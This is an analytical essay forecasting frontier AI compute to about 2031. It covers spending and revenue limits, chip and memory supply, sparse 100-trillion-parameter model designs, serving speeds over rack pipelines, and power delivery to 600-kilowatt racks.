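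### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold each year between 2022 and 2026. Most of this growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold each year. The rest came from price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, which improves about 1.4-fold each year.

Spending can't keep rising at this rate for long. Nesov calls $140 billion for one system in 2028 borderline plausible, but the same trend leads to $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If the trend holds, the compute of the largest systems will grow by a factor of about 2,000 from 2022 to 2028. If spending then levels off, compute will grow only as fast as compute per dollar, about 1.4 times a year, and the next factor of 2,000 will take about 22 years, until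 around 2050. Nesov later allowed for spending that rises by 10 per cent a year. Compute then grows about 1.55 times a year, roughly a third of the current rate on a logarithmic scale, and reaches the second factor of 2,000 around 2045.

One objection is that chip designers would have to cut their very large profit margins once spending stalled, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replies that even if margins worth 60 per cent of a system's cost vanished, this one-time gain would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Growth could also be slower than he expects, because sales of AI chips pay for much of the research that improves the next ones. If sales stop growing, the yearly improvement factor of 1.4 may fall too.

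His cost trend may be too steep, though. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every 13 months, which is growth of 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the same $25 billion in 2026 would grow to about $90 billion in 2028 and $320 billion in 2030, and would not reach $770 billion until 2031.

Nesov described this as a scenario in which AI fails to earn enough, and said he didn't particularly expect it.

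### Revenue has beaten the companies' plans

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. But Epoch AI noted that both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026, and that Anthropic's might already have slowed to sevenfold.

Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in three months. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the start of January to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI together at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled over twelve months, about its old pace, so the surprise came mostly from Anthropic. The total slightly overstates Anthropic's contribution relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic books the full price of what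 it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its own share.

This weakens Nesov's argument for 2028, but a 2030 system would be harder to pay for. If a year's use costs a third of the hardware price, a $770 billion system would cost its user about $250 billion a year. If the two companies' combined revenue doubled every year from August 2026, it would reach $1.7 trillion in August 2030. Split equally, that is $840 billion each, and the system would take 30 per cent of one company's revenue. If revenue grew by 50 per cent a year instead, each company would earn about $270 billion, and the system would take nearly all of it. The slowdown would therefore arrive on Nesov's schedule only if AI revenue grew far more slowly than it does now, though it would not necessarily have to stop growing.

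You and Bye are unsure which way this will go. The 2026 jump may be a one-off, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful, much as ChatGPT's release produced a burst of growth that later faded. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. They see this as a hint of slowing, but warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to rely on. They also point out that revenue can't triple every year for long, because in about six years it would equal the present world economy.

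The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, build most of the data centers and have to fund them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. A $200 billion training system would take about a fifth of the 2027 total. But Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings to keep increasing their spending.

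The Information described capital as the main bottleneck for new data centers when introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Those three companies rent out AI chips and are much smaller than the hyperscalers, so they are likely to run short of capital sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Epoch AI's conclusion seems more applicable to the largest training runs, at least to 2028.

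### Lead times

Edelman and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that growth would slow even if investors had the money. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the results before they commit to the next one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower kinds of construction. Their estimates are:

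| Main constraint | Compute investment by one company | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
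| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From this they conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035. They get 2035 by letting the delays accumulate. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

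The examples behind the table also vary widely. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, where Edelman and Ho would normally expect one to two years. Crusoe planned to bring Abilene to 1.2 GW two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 GW, was due to take four or five. Such variation between sites of similar size makes it hard to be confident about a trend of one year per tenfold increase, and Edelman and Ho accept that the true figure could be as low as four months. Builders can also put up several buildings at once, or apply for permits before the funding is in place.

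So far, investors haven't behaved as the argument requires. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth that Edelman and Ho started from, and it signed contracts well before it could know the returns. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2 before late 2027, and that gap might be an early sign of longer lead times, though a single gap is weak evidence.

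Edelman and Ho's argument applies to all of a company's compute. They thought training runs could keep growing fivefold each year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of that compute. Lead times still limit how companies can respond to a shortage. A chip factory begun at the end of 2026 would reach full production in 2030 or 2031, so any extra chips for 2028 have to come from existing factories.

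### Why nobody should train for two years

Longer runs have been another source of growth. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects this to stop because a very long run wastes the progress that happens while it is under way. A developer who starts early gets more days of training but has to use older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI combines the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms with its estimate that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. Waiting a year therefore multiplies the value of each day of training by 3 × 1.35, or 4.05. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of L years achieves a result proportional to:

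L ÷ 4.05^L

This is largest at L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run. The 90 per cent range is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year. The calculation doesn't account for developers' ability to add new chips during a run.

The trend toward longer training runs reaches the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers don't add chips to compensate, compute growth then slows from 5 times a year to 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4), or from 4 times a year to 2.9. On a logarithmic scale, that removes between a fifth and a quarter of the growth, which is less than the third that longer runs have supplied since 2018.

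Results change only gradually around the nine-month limit. By the formula above, a four-month run achieves 80 per cent as much as one of 8.6 months, and a full year achieves 94 per cent. Lengthening a run from four months to 8.6 more than doubles its FLOP total but improves the result by only about a quarter, which is a poor trade when competitors release models every few months. Developers may well stop lengthening their runs before they reach the limit. The projections of 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP for 2028 assume runs of three or four months, so they will not fall when this trend ends.

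### Chips and memory

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity was growing 3.3 times a year since 2022. The total still reflects the surge of 2023, but if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, it will eventually grow at that rate too.

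The data show signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and timing may explain them, because Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin but had recorded no sales of it in the quarter that ended in July. Other suppliers are still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

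An AI chip needs advanced logic dies, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. These companies can get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other computers. But they already use almost all of the memory and packaging, so AI chip output can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity for those two.

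Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory has since become the larger concern. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Together with the 90 per cent figure, this rise makes memory the most likely reason for chip output to fall short of orders, though it doesn't prove a shortage, because newer chips also carry more memory.

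### How much of the world's compute the labs can take

The leading developers have been able to increase their computing power faster than chip supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was probably still under half with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab included. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025.

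In You's example, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the total and keep growing fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $2 trillion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2029. You thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

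Epoch AI's later figure for chip sales shortens this timetable. If world compute grows 2.5 times a year instead of 3, the two companies' share rises from 20 to 80 per cent in about three years, or by 2029. In practice, their growth would become harder to sustain before then, because other customers hold long contracts and the remaining compute gets more expensive. Chip rental prices had already risen about 30 per cent in 2026 when You wrote in May. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly well above the usual price. If Anthropic did pay a premium for a competitor's two-year-old data center, it was short of chips more than money.

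Rising revenue makes this worse in one respect, because serving the customers who bring it in also takes chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. More efficient serving has helped, since capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If demand still exceeds supply, a company has to choose between serving paying customers and training a larger model, and in 2025 companies put serving customers ahead of the largest training runs.

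### Which limit binds first

A training run at the upper end of the 2028 range, 5e28 FLOP in FP8, would need the equivalent of about 6 million H100s for four months at 40 per cent utilisation. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its compute grows only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, it will have about 17 million by mid-2028, and the run will take 36 per cent of them. That share is large but not absurd, and slightly above the roughly one third that Nesov assumes. If OpenAI keeps growing 4 times a year, it will have about 54 million, and the run will need only 11 per cent.

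In the slower case, the trend cannot continue. A run 4 to 5 times larger in mid-2029 would need 57 to 71 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and another increase of that size in 2030 would need nearly all of it or more. In the faster case, OpenAI and Anthropic reach You's figure of 80 per cent of world supply at about the same time. In both cases, chip supply limits the largest runs from about 2029. Runs will probably stop getting longer before then, in 2027 if they have not already, but this slows growth less, and developers can make up for it by using more chips while they are available.

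Money could still slow the growth first if revenue soon falls short of expectations. Nesov expects a leading company to control about 10 GW at the end of 2027, which would cost $85 billion to $130 billion a year on Epoch AI's model. If the combined revenue of two equal companies grew only 50 per cent a year from August 2026, each would be earning about $118 billion a year in August 2028, and compute could take all of it.

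## What would a 100-trillion-parameter model need?

Training a model with 100 trillion parameters could take from about 6e27 to more than 1e30 FLOP, depending on how many of the parameters each token uses and how much text is available. The 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP projected for the largest run of 2028 would be enough for some designs of this size, but others would need far more. The parameters would fill 50 to 100 terabytes of memory, several times what a current Nvidia rack holds. This matters little for the main training run but slows the finished model when it answers users.

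### From parameters to compute

With only active parameters counted, the rule of six is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The Apple study *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with a layer-by-layer count of the operations in mixture-of-experts models. The two agreed closely at every sparsity level tested.

The rule doesn't fix the number of tokens. Researchers look for the compute-optimal mix, the split of a given budget between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token). According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the well-known Chinchilla experiments put it at about 20 tokens per parameter for a run of 6e23 FLOP, and Meta measured about 40 for Llama 3 at 4e25. Both figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. At 20 tokens per parameter,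 a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 2,000 trillion tokens:

6 × 1e14 × 2e15 = 1.2e30 FLOP

Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.2e30 FLOP, six times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Doing this in four months, in FP8 at 40 per cent utilisation, would require about 230,000 Rubin racks drawing 52 GW. At 40 tokens per parameter, the compute, number of racks and power would all double.

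Sparsity changes the result completely. With 8x sparsity the model has 12.5 trillion active parameters, and with 30x sparsity it has 3.3 trillion. A budget of 2e28 FLOP then buys:

2e28 ÷ (6 × 12.5e12) = 270 trillion tokens

2e28 ÷ (6 × 3.33e12) = 1,000 trillion tokens

So a run at the low end of the 2028 range could train either model. Whether that would be a good use of the compute depends on how well very sparse models learn and whether enough text exists to train them.

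### How well sparse models learn

Abnar and colleagues trained many small mixture-of-experts models on compute budgets between 3e19 and 1e21 FLOP, with sparsity (the share of experts inactive for any one token) as high as 98 per cent. For a fixed budget, loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best model at higher sparsity had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it trained on more tokens. The benefit of sparsity did not shrink as budgets grew.

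Nesov bases his projections on this study. He reads from its charts that a model with 8x sparsity learns as much as a dense one trained with 3 times the compute, and that 30x sparsity raises this to 6 times. The best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors. Starting from Llama 3's ratio of 40, he gets 120 at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. Abnar and colleagues don't state these multiples.

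A run of 2e28 FLOP is 20 million times larger than the largest in their experiments. Their formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but only 68 per cent among held-out models with 98 per cent of their experts inactive. A 30x design would be nearly as sparse as those held-out models, with about 97 per cent of its parameters inactive. Even among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, possibly because they perform fewer operations per token.

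More recently, Sarkar, Tang and Zha at Amazon fitted their own formula to models with up to 79 billion total parameters in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) and found the same three patterns in loss, total size and active size. When they compared models on FLOP alone, the sparsest model they considered was always the best.

That changed when they counted the time real hardware takes. Sparse models spend more time sending tokens to experts and collecting the results, so utilisation falls. In one example with a budget of 3.3e21 FLOP, the best model according to the formula had 98.5 per cent of its parameters inactive, or about 67x sparsity. But models beyond about 25x sparsity could not finish the planned compute in five days on four servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, and a less sparse model reached a lower predicted loss in the same time. Lower utilisation probably also counts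 against very sparse models on a cluster of thousands of racks, though the 25x limit doesn't carry over.

Nesov, by contrast, assumes 40 per cent utilisation at both 8x and 30x sparsity. If utilisation were only 30 per cent at 30x, the same hardware would deliver 1.5e28 FLOP instead of 2e28, and the advantage he gives 30x over 8x would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.5.

### Is there enough text?

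Nesov assumes that a developer can gather about 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, perhaps half of it text. Developers have disclosed much smaller datasets. *Slowdown After 2028* gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It puts Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion before filtering. The 1,000 trillion tokens in the 30x example are about four times that. The leading companies also have code, video and their users' conversations, but outsiders don't know how much of this they train on.

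The obvious remedy is to reuse text. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, experiments from 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that up to about five passes over the data are nearly as good as fresh text, and that up to 15 are still of some use. A reader objected there that these experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. A dataset of tens of trillions may already cover most things many times in different words, so further passes could lose their value sooner. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this kind of overlap. This explains why each new token is worth less in a large dataset, but it doesn't settle how many times the whole dataset can be reused.

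Larger models also tolerate repetition less well. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on small datasets for up to 16 passes. After many passes, loss stopped falling and began to rise, because the models were overfitting, which means memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Their simplest formula adds a penalty for this to the usual terms:

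loss = minimum loss + model-size term + token term + P × repeats × parameters ÷ unique tokens

The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits. The penalty grows with every repeat, so a developer with spare compute eventually gains more by enlarging the model than by making another pass over the data.

Nesov uses a simple version of this idea, splitting the shortfall in text equally between a larger model and more passes. If a run would ideally have 4 times as much text as exists, he makes the model twice as large as the ideal and trains it for two passes. He says only that a May 2026 paper can be taken to "vaguely suggest" this equal split. Experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, published that month, allow a rough check. In one test they had 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. If repeated text were as useful as new text, the best choice would have been 700 million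 parameters and ten passes. Splitting that tenfold shortfall equally gives 2.2 billion parameters and about three passes. Their formula recommended this design, and it scored best of the three they trained.

Their other two tests, with shortfalls of 12-fold and 8-fold, fit less well, since the formula recommended five passes where an equal split gives about three. Better training methods would favour repetition even more. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting constant by about 70 per cent with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero. With 250 million unique tokens and 1e19 FLOP, a model of 1 billion parameters trained this way for six passes clearly beat one of 3 billion trained the ordinary way for two. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also criticises existing recommendations for keeping the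 training settings fixed as models grow. Nesov's rule may therefore make the models of 2028 somewhat too large.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they say they cannot confirm that it holds at the frontier. They also used dense models, so it is unclear whether overfitting in a sparse model depends on its active parameters or its total parameters, which may be 30 times as many. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites further evidence that the best number of passes depends on model size, which is a reason not to estimate that number from small experiments.

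With Nesov's ratios and his rule for scarce text, a model of exactly 100 trillion parameters would need the following:

| Design | Active parameters | Training tokens | Passes | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, unlimited text | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1 | 1.2e30 FLOP |
| 8x sparsity, unlimited text | 12.5 trillion | 1,500 trillion | 1 | 1.1e29 FLOP |
| 8x sparsity, 200 trillion unique tokens | 12.5 trillion | 390 trillion | 2.0 | 2.9e28 FLOP |
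| 30x sparsity, unlimited text | 3.3 trillion | 800 trillion | 1 | 1.6e28 FLOP |
| 30x sparsity, 200 trillion unique tokens | 3.3 trillion | 320 trillion | 1.6 | 6.4e27 FLOP |

When text is scarce, developers build a larger model than they otherwise would with the same compute, so a model of a given size takes less compute to train. It also learns less than it would with all the text it could use.

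### Nesov's model sizes for 2023 to 2031

Nesov applies this reasoning to every year in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He estimates the year's largest run, derives the active parameters and multiplies by the sparsity. For 2028 he starts with 2e28 FLOP and 30x sparsity:

ideal active parameters = √(2e28 ÷ (6 × 240)) = 3.7 trillion

ideal training tokens = 240 × 3.7 trillion = 900 trillion

shortfall = 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5

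active parameters after the split = 3.7 trillion × √4.5 = 7.9 trillion

total parameters = 30 × 7.9 trillion = about 240 trillion

The run would make 2.1 passes over the 200 trillion unique tokens. The last column of the table gives the largest model, with parameters in FP4, that he thinks the Nvidia hardware of the time could serve at up to 80 tokens per second.

| Model year | Compute (FLOP) | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes | Hardware limit on total |
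|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1e25 | 8x | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2e26 | 8x | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1 | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6e26 | 8x | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 1 | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 8x | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6e27 | 8x | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 30x | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 | 442 trillion |
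| 2029 | 8e28 | 30x | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1e29 | 30x | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 | 30x | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 | Not estimated |

Nesov's sizes for closed models are guesses. He has no inside information about the largest models of 2026, which probably include Mythos 5. He gets 10 trillion parameters for them from his estimate of their compute and an assumption of 8x sparsity. His figure for 2023 is not far from GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters, but a rumour is only weak evidence for his method. For 2024 the method gives a model too large for the hardware of the time, so he thinks the actual models were considerably smaller.

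The jump from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 exaggerates the progress. Total parameters grow 24-fold, but active parameters grow only sixfold and compute about 15-fold. Much of the growth in total size comes from the assumed switch from 8x to 30x sparsity, which Nesov estimates would double what each FLOP achieves. If text were plentiful, the 2028 run would therefore be equivalent to using 30 times the compute of the 2026 run. He lowers this to perhaps 20 times because of the 4.5-fold shortfall in text, and he is unsure how much of the gain would remain. He estimates that the 2028 model might improve on Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 improved on Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 4.5. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale, because sparsity stays at 30x and the shortfall reaches 15-fold.

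Nesov's estimate of 240 trillion total parameters depends on some assumptions far more than on others. If training methods improve enough for a developer to cover the whole shortfall in text with repetition, the model needs only its ideal 3.7 trillion active parameters, and about 110 trillion in total. With 400 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, his rule gives 170 trillion total parameters, and with 100 trillion tokens it gives about 330 trillion. Nesov holds the best number of tokens per parameter constant for a given sparsity, but a reader suggested that it keeps rising with compute. That would make little difference, because doubling the ratio shrinks the model by only 16 per cent once text is scarce. Sparsity matters most, since at 8x the same 2e28 FLOP gives 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total. A 100-trillion-parameter model is therefore an ordinary size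 for a 2e28 FLOP run with a sparsity between 8x and the level behind the 240 trillion estimate.

Developers might still choose a much smaller model, as they have before. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI explains that the surge of users after ChatGPT made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. The extra training is a one-time cost, while the smaller size makes every answer cheaper. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B with much more compute than Llama 2 70B but kept the same number of parameters.

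Nesov still expects the largest models to be at least about as big as his estimates. The cost of serving a model depends mostly on its active parameters and the length of the conversations, so a developer saves little by cutting total parameters. He estimates that his 2028 model would be priced at about $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5, because it would have 6 times the active parameters and he expects Rubin chips to make each operation about 1.8 times cheaper. The shortage of text also makes the older strategy of training a small model for longer less practical, since that takes even more tokens. Very large totals are therefore plausible for 2028, though a company short of chips for its paying users would still have reason to reduce the active parameters.

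### Fitting the parameters in memory

A model with 100 trillion parameters takes up 100 terabytes in FP8 and 50 in FP4. The first Blackwell racks have about 14 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the later Blackwell Ultra and Rubin racks have about 20. Kyber as first designed would have had 147 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model in FP8 with 47 terabytes left over.

The main training run has far more memory than it needs. Besides the parameters themselves, it has to store corrections and running averages for each one, which in a common setup brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 terabytes. The roughly 8,900 Rubin racks of a 2 GW system have 184,000 terabytes of memory. Traffic between racks is a harder problem, and it is one reason utilisation falls as models get sparser.

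A company serving the model to users wants each copy to occupy as few racks as possible. The usual way to spread a copy over several racks is a pipeline, in which each rack holds a consecutive group of layers. After a token passes through one rack's layers, that rack sends a small set of intermediate results to the next. The heavy traffic between experts stays on the fast links inside each rack, so the connections between racks carry little data and a model can span many racks.

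### What a pipeline costs in speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters out of memory. *Token economics* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the time this takes as the sum of two parts, with all sizes in bytes:

reading time = parameters ÷ memory bandwidth + conversations × stored context ÷ memory bandwidth

The stored context (the KV cache) is the model's working record of each conversation. The first part uses the total parameters because many simultaneous users will need nearly every expert. This part is the same for one conversation as for a thousand, so serving many users together shares each read of the parameters among them but can't make any single answer faster.

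Packages in the same rack read their memory simultaneously, but racks in a pipeline work on a conversation one after another, so the racks' reading times add up. Nesov calculates that reading all of a package's memory takes 24 milliseconds for first-generation Blackwell, 36 for Blackwell Ultra, which has more memory at the same speed, and 13 for Rubin. He also assumes that the model produces three tokens per pass through speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once.

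Five Rubin racks can hold a 100-trillion-parameter model in FP4 with about half their memory free for conversations. Reading the parameters takes 31 milliseconds in all. Each rack also reads the context of the conversations it is handling at that moment, which adds about 7 milliseconds over the whole pipeline. Three tokens every 38 milliseconds come to just under 80 per second. The same calculation for the other racks gives:

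| Rack | Memory per rack | Racks per copy in FP4 | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 14 TB | 8 | 30 tokens per second |
| Blackwell Ultra | 20 TB | 5 | 30 tokens per second |
| Rubin | 20 TB | 5 | just under 80 tokens per second |
| Kyber with Rubin Ultra | 110 TB | 1 | 230 tokens per second |

The Kyber row uses Nesov's more cautious memory estimate, which assumes 12 layers of memory chips per stack instead of the 16 in Nvidia's original plan. The speeds are upper limits that leave out the time for arithmetic and for communication between chips. Serving in FP8 would double the number of racks and roughly halve the speed in the first three rows.

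Nesov's hardware limits come from the same method. At 80 tokens per second, he allows a pipeline of at most four Rubin racks, which hold 83 trillion parameters in FP4. He chose that speed himself, and a longer pipeline would still work, but more slowly. His 240-trillion-parameter model would need about 12 Rubin racks and run at no more than 36 tokens per second. Some users would accept that speed from the most capable model available if they could use a faster one for everyday work.

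### Why reinforcement learning suffers more

In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the training software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt can be many thousands of tokens long, and the model has to produce them in order.

An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 56 minutes at 30 tokens per second, 21 minutes at 80 and 7 minutes at 230. If the developer makes 1,000 successive updates and waits for attempts of this length each time, the stage lasts 39 days on Blackwell racks, 15 on Rubin and 5 on Kyber. More racks would let the model make more attempts at once, but each attempt would take just as long. Developers can recover some of the waiting time by starting new attempts before the old ones are done, but the model then learns partly from attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself.

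A very large model on small racks could therefore finish its main training on schedule but still be released late, or with less reinforcement learning than its developer wanted. Nesov suggests that long reasoning makes speed more important now than it was for GPT-4, which could be slow without delaying its own training.

### Spreading the experts, and Google's larger domains

A developer can avoid the pipeline by spreading the experts of every layer over many servers, so that all the servers read their share of the parameters at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has served its V3 model this way, with about 700 billion total parameters. A reader on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* cited this deployment as evidence that the method can be reasonably efficient. If it used Nvidia's H800 chips, its smallest unit had 25.6 terabytes of memory, which corresponds to 320 chips in 40 servers.

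But each token then has to cross the slower network twice in every layer, once to reach its experts and once to return. For a model with 100 layers, that is 200 crossings per pass. At 80 tokens per second with three tokens per pass, a pass can last at most 37.5 milliseconds, so each crossing would have to take less than 0.19 milliseconds even if nothing else took any time. Nesov doubts that the largest models can maintain a good speed this way without costing much more to run. DeepSeek's example shows that the method works for a model less than a hundredth the size of this one, so his doubt is reasonable but untested.

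Google avoids much of the problem by using larger scale-up domains. Its Ironwood TPU links up to 9,216 chips with 192 gigabytes each, or about 1,770 terabytes in total. In FP8, a 100-trillion-parameter model would take up only 6 per cent of that. The chips are linked in a grid and connect directly only to their neighbours, so data for distant chips has to pass through others, but it never has to use the slower network. According to SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference*, messages between Nvidia's Blackwell chips take several times as long to arrive as those between TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, though Rubin reduces the delay.

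In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov argued that only Ironwood could efficiently serve models with tens of trillions of parameters until Nvidia had delivered enough Kyber racks, in late 2028 or 2029. Google is building these TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, so the two companies would take the next step in model size first. He later calculated that Rubin's faster memory lets a pipeline of ordinary Oberon racks serve models of up to 83 trillion parameters at what he considers a good speed, so a company without TPUs can also reach tens of trillions before Kyber arrives. The TPUs' advantage is now mainly in larger models and in faster reinforcement learning.

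A developer with 2e28 FLOP in 2028 but only Rubin racks for serving could also train a less sparse model. At 8x sparsity, Nesov's method gives 75 trillion total parameters, which is within his limit. By his estimate of the gains from sparsity, this model would have about half the effective compute of a 30x model, or more than half if the 30x model had lower utilisation or was hurt more by the shortage of text. The 8x model would cost somewhat more per token to serve, because it has 9.4 trillion active parameters instead of 7.9 trillion, but it would need four racks per copy instead of 12.

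## How does a 600-kilowatt rack get its electricity?

Nvidia plans to supply racks of this size with direct current at 800 volts, instead of the 54 volts its racks use internally today. The higher voltage allows much thinner conductors, though Nvidia also plans liquid-cooled equipment that would deliver up to 570 kilowatts at 54 volts. The Rubin racks likely to train the largest models of 2028 need neither, because they draw around 225 kilowatts and can run on the supplies that data centers already use.

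### From the substation to the chip

Electric power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and loses less energy as heat in the wires. Utilities therefore deliver electricity at high voltage, and each site lowers the voltage in steps. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual steps. Alternating current (AC) arrives at about 35,000 volts, and transformers lower it to 415 volts. The current passes through a battery-backed supply that covers short outages, then runs along the hall to the racks. Inside each rack, units called power shelves convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 volts. A thick copper bar, the busbar, carries the direct current to the trays that hold the chips, where smaller converters lower the voltage again.

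The processor itself runs at only 0.8 to 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider*, a Stanford study of power delivery (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). The last conversion must happen right beside the chip. A Blackwell package can draw 1,200 watts, which at 1 volt is 1,200 amperes, more than an entire 600-kilowatt rack would draw at 800 volts.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain at a working Meta data center, a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 Blackwell packages. Each main switchboard carries about 3 megawatts, of which Meta planned 2.7 for computers and 0.3 for cooling. Smaller panels below it, rated at 197.5 kilowatts each, feed the racks. A 600-kilowatt rack would need more than three of those panels. One switchboard could power only four such racks, with 11 per cent of its computing budget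 left over. Meta already leaves up to 10 per cent of its power unused because racks don't divide evenly among the switchboards, and larger racks make that harder to avoid. New buildings can have bigger switchboards, but older buildings need rewiring.

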